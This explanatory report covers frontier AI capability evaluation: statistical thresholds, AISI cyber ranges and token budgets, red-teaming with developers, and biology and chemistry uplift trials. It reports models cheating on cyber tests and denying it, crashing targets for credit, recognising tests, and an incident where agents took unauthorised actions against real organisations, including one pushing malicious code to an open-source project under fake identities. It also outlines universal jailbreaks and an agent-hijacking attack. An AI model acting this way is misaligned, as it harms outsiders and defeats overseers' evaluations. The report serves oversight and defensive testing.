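Even with an agreed test and cut-off, a result can leave a model's class in doubt. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model passes 17 tasks out of 40, or 42.5%. The 40 tasks are a sample of all those the testers might have set, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error describes how much scores typically vary from sample to sample. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is

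√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40) ≈ 0.078

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives a range from about 27% to 58%. The result is consistent with a model far below the threshold or well above it. If the model had passed 170 of 400 tasks, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 38% to 47%, entirely below the threshold.

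With only 40 tasks, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. If officials must show that the model is above the threshold, with the whole interval over 50%, they need it to pass at least 26 tasks. If the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, it can pass no more than 14. A model that passes 15 to 25 tasks therefore counts as below the threshold in the first case and above it in the second, so a rule that sets a threshold is incomplete unless it also assigns the burden of proof.

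Adding tasks narrows the confidence interval only if the tasks are reasonably independent. Testers learn little more from ten versions of the same software flaw, with the names changed, than from one. Good tasks in specialised fields are expensive to write, so testers may be unable to expand a set of 40 tasks to 400. The interval also doesn't account for errors that affect all the tasks alike, such as poor prompting or a simulation that is easier than the real thing.

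### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Officials who cannot get more data can still decide by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. They could put a safe model in the strict class (a false alarm), which may delay useful products and keep tools from people who defend networks, or they could clear a dangerous model (a miss). Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the harm from a false alarm and L the harm from a miss.

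If officials class the model as dangerous, they are wrong with probability 1 − q, and the expected cost is (1 − q)C. If they clear it, the expected cost is qL. Classing it as dangerous is the cheaper choice when

(1 − q)C < qL

C < q(C + L)

q > C / (C + L)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the probability threshold is 50%. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is C / (C + 9C), or 10%, where C is the harm from a false alarm.

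To apply this to the model that passed 17 tasks out of 40, officials need a probability as well as an interval. Suppose that before the test they thought every success rate equally likely, and that they count the model as dangerous if its true rate is above 50%. After 17 passes, the probability that it is dangerous is about 17%, which is over the 10% line, so they should put the model in the strict class even though it scored below the threshold. After 170 passes out of 400, the probability is about 0.1%, so they should clear it.

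A common objection is that nobody can quantify the harm these errors would cause. Missing a dangerous capability might lead to nothing, or to an unprecedented disaster. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung took a moderate form of this view in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and recommended that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

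Defenders of the rule can reply that officials need to judge only how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that a rough estimate is often enough. With a 17% probability of danger, the strict class is the right choice for anyone who thinks a miss is at least five times as bad. Two officials who put the ratio at 10 and at 50 would therefore make the same decision. Officials who clear the model after 17 passes are acting as if the ratio were below about five, even if they decline to estimate it.

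This reply works better for moderate harms than for extreme ones. If a miss could lead to a pandemic, one person may put the ratio at 10 and another at 10,000. The first would class a model as dangerous if the probability of danger were above about 9%, and the second if it were above about 0.01%. No test of a few hundred tasks can show that the probability is as low as 0.01% for a model that scores anywhere near the threshold, so the second person would class almost every capable model as dangerous, whatever its score.

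C is also hard to estimate, because much of it is benefits that people would lose. In a June 2025 report on risk tiers, AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommended that risk managers consider benefits once they understand the potential harms. That order makes it harder for a developer to use a model's commercial promise to excuse a poor study of its dangers. But the rule still requires estimates of both harms and benefits, which can be hard to separate for dual-use abilities such as hacking.

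### Safety margins

A regime can build the same caution into the threshold by setting a working cut-off below the level it considers dangerous. The 10% line implies such a margin. If the danger level is 50%, officials applying that line would clear a model that passes 15 or fewer tasks on a 40-task test, a working cut-off of 37.5%. On a 400-task test, they would clear a model that passes up to 187 tasks, or just under 47%. Larger tests therefore benefit developers directly, because officials can clear safe models that score closer to the danger level.

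A margin is also needed for reasons that a larger test does not address. After a model's release, users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools the testers did not have. If officials expect such improvements to add 10 percentage points to its score within a few months, they should lower the cut-off by 10 points, however many tasks they set. The model that passed 170 of 400 tasks (42.5%) would then be above a 40% cut-off, and officials could no longer clear it on the basis of the larger test. The European Code asks signatories for a safety margin that accounts for such later improvements, errors in the tests and weaknesses in safeguards.

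Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a numerical safety margin. An early version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would give warning well before further training took a model to a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The version of the policy adopted that month allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which was easier to comply with but harder for outsiders to check.

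A cheaper approach is to set a lower threshold that triggers more testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, sets both "pre-hazard" and hazardous thresholds. The developer starts with inexpensive preliminary tests and can reserve the costly ones for models that show early signs of a dangerous ability.

Margins become hard to maintain as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, although its policy required such reports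 only for models above the threshold.

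## Benchmarks and simulated tasks

Testers need a score to compare a model with a threshold, and many scores come from automated evaluations, in which software sets the tasks, runs the model and marks the results. Britain's AISI used such evaluations in 2026 to measure how well new models could hack, and published much of the design along with the results.

American guidance on automated tests is still a draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the first version, NIST AI 800-2, from January, until 31 March 2026. The voluntary guidance covers three stages: setting an objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, added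 advice for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still refers readers to the January draft.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The network advises testers to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. AISI aims to measure how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out on its own. Its simpler tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string of letters and numbers. The hardest of these exercises require about ten years of human experience, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

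A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose flaws form a path for an attacker. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for them. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also describes the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network.

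The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from the testers' other systems. A program called a scaffold connects the model to tools, such as one that runs code, and returns their output so that the model can choose its next step. AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to stop the model from helping with hacking.

Testers then limit how much work the model can do in each run, usually by capping the number of tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. In tests published in March 2026, an average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

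A model's output varies from one run to the next, so AISI gives it several attempts. AISI gave recent models five runs at each flag task, and the leading ones ten at The Last Ones. It scores a flag task by whether the model finds the right string. On the ranges, it also counts completed steps, which shows partial progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average.

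AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

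Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, their numbers of completed runs would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, since no earlier model had finished that range. That result also poses a problem for governments that test models before release, because the version they test may be weaker than the one customers get.

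To compare models with human experts, AISI calculates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It timed experts on over a third of its flag tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the success rate, t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls. AISI reports the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Setting p to 0.8 gives

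(t/h)ᵇ = 0.25

t = h × 0.25^(1/b)

If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. AISI estimated this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

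### Why the budget changes the answer

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A tester who ran the task once would almost certainly record a failure, and ten attempts would all fail about 82% of the time. But an attacker may need only one success, and would probably get it in 100 attempts.

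Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task. Testers cannot calculate it from the model's average score on a set of tasks. For example, a model that always solves two tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 98 averages 2%, and it will still score 2% if it gets 100 attempts at each task. Testers therefore have to repeat individual tasks and look at how the successes are spread across them. In February 2026, NIST published statistical methods for this kind of problem. It used the results of 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators could often measure uncertainty more precisely.

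The 87% figure also applies only if failed attempts have no consequences beyond the cost of computing, as on a test range. A company with a good security team might notice the attacker after a few attempts and lock them out.

Testers can also set a larger token budget for longer attempts, which give a model time to explore and fix its mistakes. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July that no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no current model could finish the range.

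AISI found that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the token budget. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion.

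Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens affects them first. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the limit affects estimates of both how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving.

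Extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual computing budget. Average scores rose with newer models, but these models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

AISI now recommends that testers report a curve of results at different budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Irregular proposed setting a practical limit using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt, a 2% success rate means $500 per success, which many criminals could afford. The cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to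 runs that can no longer succeed. Stopping at the lowest point saves money, but a foreign intelligence service might be willing to pay far more, so testing for a threshold that covers well-funded attackers requires a larger budget.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its long-run trend, because it makes old and new models comparable. Officials who see only that trend would underestimate what current models can do.

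### Leaked answers and cheating

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, or it may look up the answers during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that CAISI searched its old test records for such cases. Some models had found online walkthroughs for the hacking exercises in Cybench, a public benchmark, and succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of the records. On a coding benchmark, some had succeeded in at least 0.1% of the records by looking up newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. These cases were too few to change the overall scores much.

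Testers can prevent most leaks by keeping the questions or answers private. NIST launched a platform for this in July 2026 and describes it in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

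AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement. NIST warns in its FAQs that results from so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and it hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, so the platform does not yet help officials decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because the test data is private, outside researchers cannot check the questions for mistakes.

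A model can exploit a flaw in the scoring even when the answers are kept secret. In at least 4.8% of the records from one of CAISI's internal hacking tests, models received credit for crashing the target server when they should have exploited a particular vulnerability. A tester who looked only at the scores would have mistaken these crashes for the intended exploit.

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. The institute counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt inflated its published results.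 The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore uses another AI model to search the records of each run and has staff review them by hand. This takes time, and a government may have only a few weeks with a model before release. Cheating can also spoil a whole evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

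### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. Testers who do it badly may mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability. AISI found such problems, including refusals and faults in how models used their tools, when it reviewed 6,390 records of earlier tests (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). A commercial provider may also run a model in a way that worsens its performance, for example by allowing it less text at a time.

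The usual remedy is to try different prompts and settings, but if testers keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on one set of questions, the model may do worse on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to use separate data for tuning and final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for initial exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score.

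This advice is hard to follow with a small test. Of 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, which would widen the already large margin of error around a threshold. The network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning. A government with 40 expensive expert tasks might do better to tune the model on cheaper tasks that require similar skills.

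Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. The network advises testers to report any signs that a model recognised a test, but a model may recognise one without saying so, and researchers have no settled way to measure such unstated recognition.

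### Tests that are too easy

AISI's flag tasks are close to the limit of what they can measure. Only six take a human more than eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

When a model passes nearly every task, testers cannot calculate a reliable time horizon. They need to see success fall as tasks get longer to estimate h and b in the formula above, and without enough failures many values fit almost equally well. They can conclude only that the horizon is long. Ties between models also become harder to interpret, because two models can both score near the top of a test even if one is much better at harder work. Some sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched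 it on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

When a test becomes too easy, the immediate remedy is to add longer and harder tasks, and AISI is building new ranges. However, replacing a test breaks the comparison with older models, which matters for how regimes revise their thresholds. Counting the steps a model completes also helps, because it can distinguish between models that all fail to finish.

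A difficult test may still be easier than a real attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results reasonably support this conclusion, which is worrying because many organisations have weak defences.

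Failures on a simulated task can mislead as well. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack that equipment.

AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a real system, in which models searched the institute's own cloud environment for security mistakes. Using its own environment gave AISI a realistic target that it still controlled.

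### Unauthorised actions on the internet

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and traced it to a cyber evaluation. The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

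In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

Such behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

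The agents did not break out of their sandbox, since AISI had given them open internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since other agents went out of bounds with correct instructions.

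The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, with open internet access and the filters off, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". AISI had already seen a warning sign in a model that, faced with an impossible task, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. It had published an account of that case a week before the discovery. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. Still, nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the incident revealed a tendency that a score for hacking ability would not have shown.

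The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

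AISI has since changed how it runs these tests. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which had been the default on the ranges. The institute began building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It also added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and arranged to work with METR on an independent review. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

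Tighter controls may make the tests less realistic, since a human attacker can download whatever tools they need. Testers can partly compensate by supplying tools in advance or imitating parts of the internet inside the sandbox. AISI has also used simulations to study the behaviour itself. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

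## Red-teaming and human trials

A benchmark covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and it doesn't test what people could do with the model's answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but it was unclear whether an untrained person could use such answers in a laboratory. Governments therefore also rely on red-teamers, who can follow up a surprising answer or try an attack that no fixed test includes, and on trials that measure how much a model helps the people using it.

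### Inside a government red-team exercise

AISI and CAISI carried out some of the best-documented exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, under voluntary agreements. Both companies published accounts that September, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both accounts describe serious failures in the company's own safeguards, even though companies have reason to present such work favorably.

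For its work with OpenAI, AISI brought together biosecurity experts and people who specialise in attacking AI systems. CAISI's team had expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents. According to NIST, evaluators from other American agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. This matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that flags dangerous conversations, and has since deployed it on Claude.

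What testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them. Between them, the two companies provided all of the following in 2025.

| What testers receive | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | What an attacker without inside help can get |
| A "helpful-only" model, with refusals removed | What the model can do if its safeguards fail |
| Several versions, from unprotected to fully guarded | Which layer of protection stops which attack |
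| Safeguard designs, content policies and lists of known weaknesses | Where to look first |
| The safety monitor's reasoning or its live scores | How close an attack came to working |
| An account that the company will not ban | How far a persistent attacker could get |

AISI began probing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases.

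The testers mainly sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates a jailbreak as strong if the answers it elicits are almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It also records how much expert time the attack took to develop. OpenAI graded its outside testers' findings against internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded those thresholds.

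AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led the company to change how it enforced its policies or to train its filters further. At Anthropic, one universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and act for its user. The team at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

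Testers with inside information find weaknesses that most attackers would miss, so their success does not show that an attack would be easy for anyone else. By the end of the OpenAI exercise, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the full system. It triggered many warnings while developing them, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's two aims in this work, to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. These aims can conflict, because a team that has spent three months helping to strengthen a company's safeguards is not the ideal judge of whether they are good enough. The conflict is tolerable while AISI has no power to approve or block a release, but a regulator would do better to give the two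 jobs to different people.

### Dangerous models and weak safeguards

Suppose experts ask two models the same set of dangerous questions. Model A gives useful answers to 70% of them with its safeguards removed, but to only 2% in its public version. Model B has no safeguards and gives useful answers to 10%. Testers who used only the public products would conclude that B was five times as dangerous as A.

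That ranking holds only while A's safeguards work. If someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals the weights, A will answer close to 70% of the questions, while B will still answer about 10%. Conversely, a demonstration that B never refuses may cause alarm even though B's answers add little to what a search engine provides.

A regime that sorts models by capability should therefore use the 70% and 10% figures. Officials deciding whether A is ready for release also need to know how hard its safeguards are to defeat. AISI measured this for two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse. Defeating the later one's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

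More capable models are not reliably better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. Companies defend most heavily against biological misuse, so protection can also vary within a single model, and a claim that a model is well guarded should specify which kind of request it is guarded against.

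### How an uplift study works

Red-teamers can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but they are experts and can recognise when an answer is wrong. An uplift study tests whether the model helps the people a government is worried about, who are often novices and may miss those errors. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or ordinary tools such as a search engine, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other. Researchers need the group without the model as a control because some people would succeed without it.

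The word "uplift" is ambiguous because researchers who study workplace productivity use it for any improvement in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each study by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison. "Model X provides no uplift" might then become "access to model X did not raise the share of biology novices who completed a laboratory task in eight weeks, compared with internet access". The longer version makes clear that the study did not cover trained biologists.

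The researchers must also decide how many people to recruit. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of reporting a benefit when there is none. The value 1.282 gives the study a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit of the expected size, which statisticians call 90% power. If researchers expect the model to raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, then

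n ≈ 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.0467 ≈ 72

If only 6.6% of people succeed without the model and 13.2% succeed with it, the trial needs about 350 people per group by the same formula. Rare successes are therefore a serious problem for trials of difficult tasks, which are the tasks that matter most for security.

### Results from the laboratory

The 18.8% and 40.4% figures come from the planning of the largest laboratory trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants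 worked without guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

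Other measures suggest modest help. About 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the main tasks, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have had no effect, but they probably did not triple the chance of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

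*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. They predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. A government that relied on expert opinion would have overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the models helped them.

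One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later paper from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offers another, based on participants' notebooks and chat records for one of the hardest tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used the right materials and method, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and seemed to show that poor hands-on skill was holding them back.

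The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the reanalysis makes it unsafe to apply the 2025 result to current models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience for security.

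Newer models still make serious mistakes. In October, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested how well models could plan a standard genetic technique. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. It rarely lacked basic knowledge but made errors that an experienced biologist would normally catch. A novice might not catch them, but no trial of comparable size has tested novices with models this recent.

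### Results from tasks on paper and on computers

Models seem to help more when the work does not involve a laboratory. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus, and found that the odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher with a frontier model than with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people would succeed without a model. If 10% would, their odds are 1 to 9, and 4.7 times those odds is a success rate of about 34%. A starting rate of 50% would rise to about 82%.

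*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on eight sets of computer-based problems. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which sounds much less impressive. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without a model, and 47 people with technical training did the longer tasks.

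The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. People may therefore do better as they learn to use the models, so a trial can go out of date even if the models don't change.

Amazon's trial is the main recent evidence on chemistry. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan using the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The researchers counted the model's help as "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and improved a score by at least 10% of its range.

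Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemistry cases and 19% of the biology cases. Neither field showed material uplift, but the radiological plans did. An evaluator who had only tested whether the model could teach like an expert would have reported a concern in all four fields. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked. With roughly 35 to 50 people per group in each field, the trial could also have missed smaller effects.

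Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Because the new protections were in place during the retest, it does not show how much help someone could get by defeating them.

A trial that AISI commissioned from RAND shows how safeguards can obscure a model's capabilities. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised novices' success rate by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained people by 5, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or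 more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the guarded products helped lower-skilled attackers, and it probably understates how much the models could help them without safeguards.

### Objections to human testing

Critics of red-teaming point out that the result depends on who does the probing. An expert with a new technique may defeat a system in an afternoon after another team has failed for a month. Reporting the team's skills, access and hours reduces this problem by showing readers how much effort a system withstood. Using several teams with different backgrounds would reduce it further. In a November 2026 case study, UK AISI showed a related problem in tests of the monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving AI, where the way testers select their attacks can make the evaluation misleading.

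Red-teaming also can't be repeated exactly, because testers learn as they go and developers change the system between rounds. But a successful attack can become a fixed test. OpenAI, for example, tested later versions of its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. These tests show whether the company has fixed old problems, but finding new ones still requires open-ended probing.

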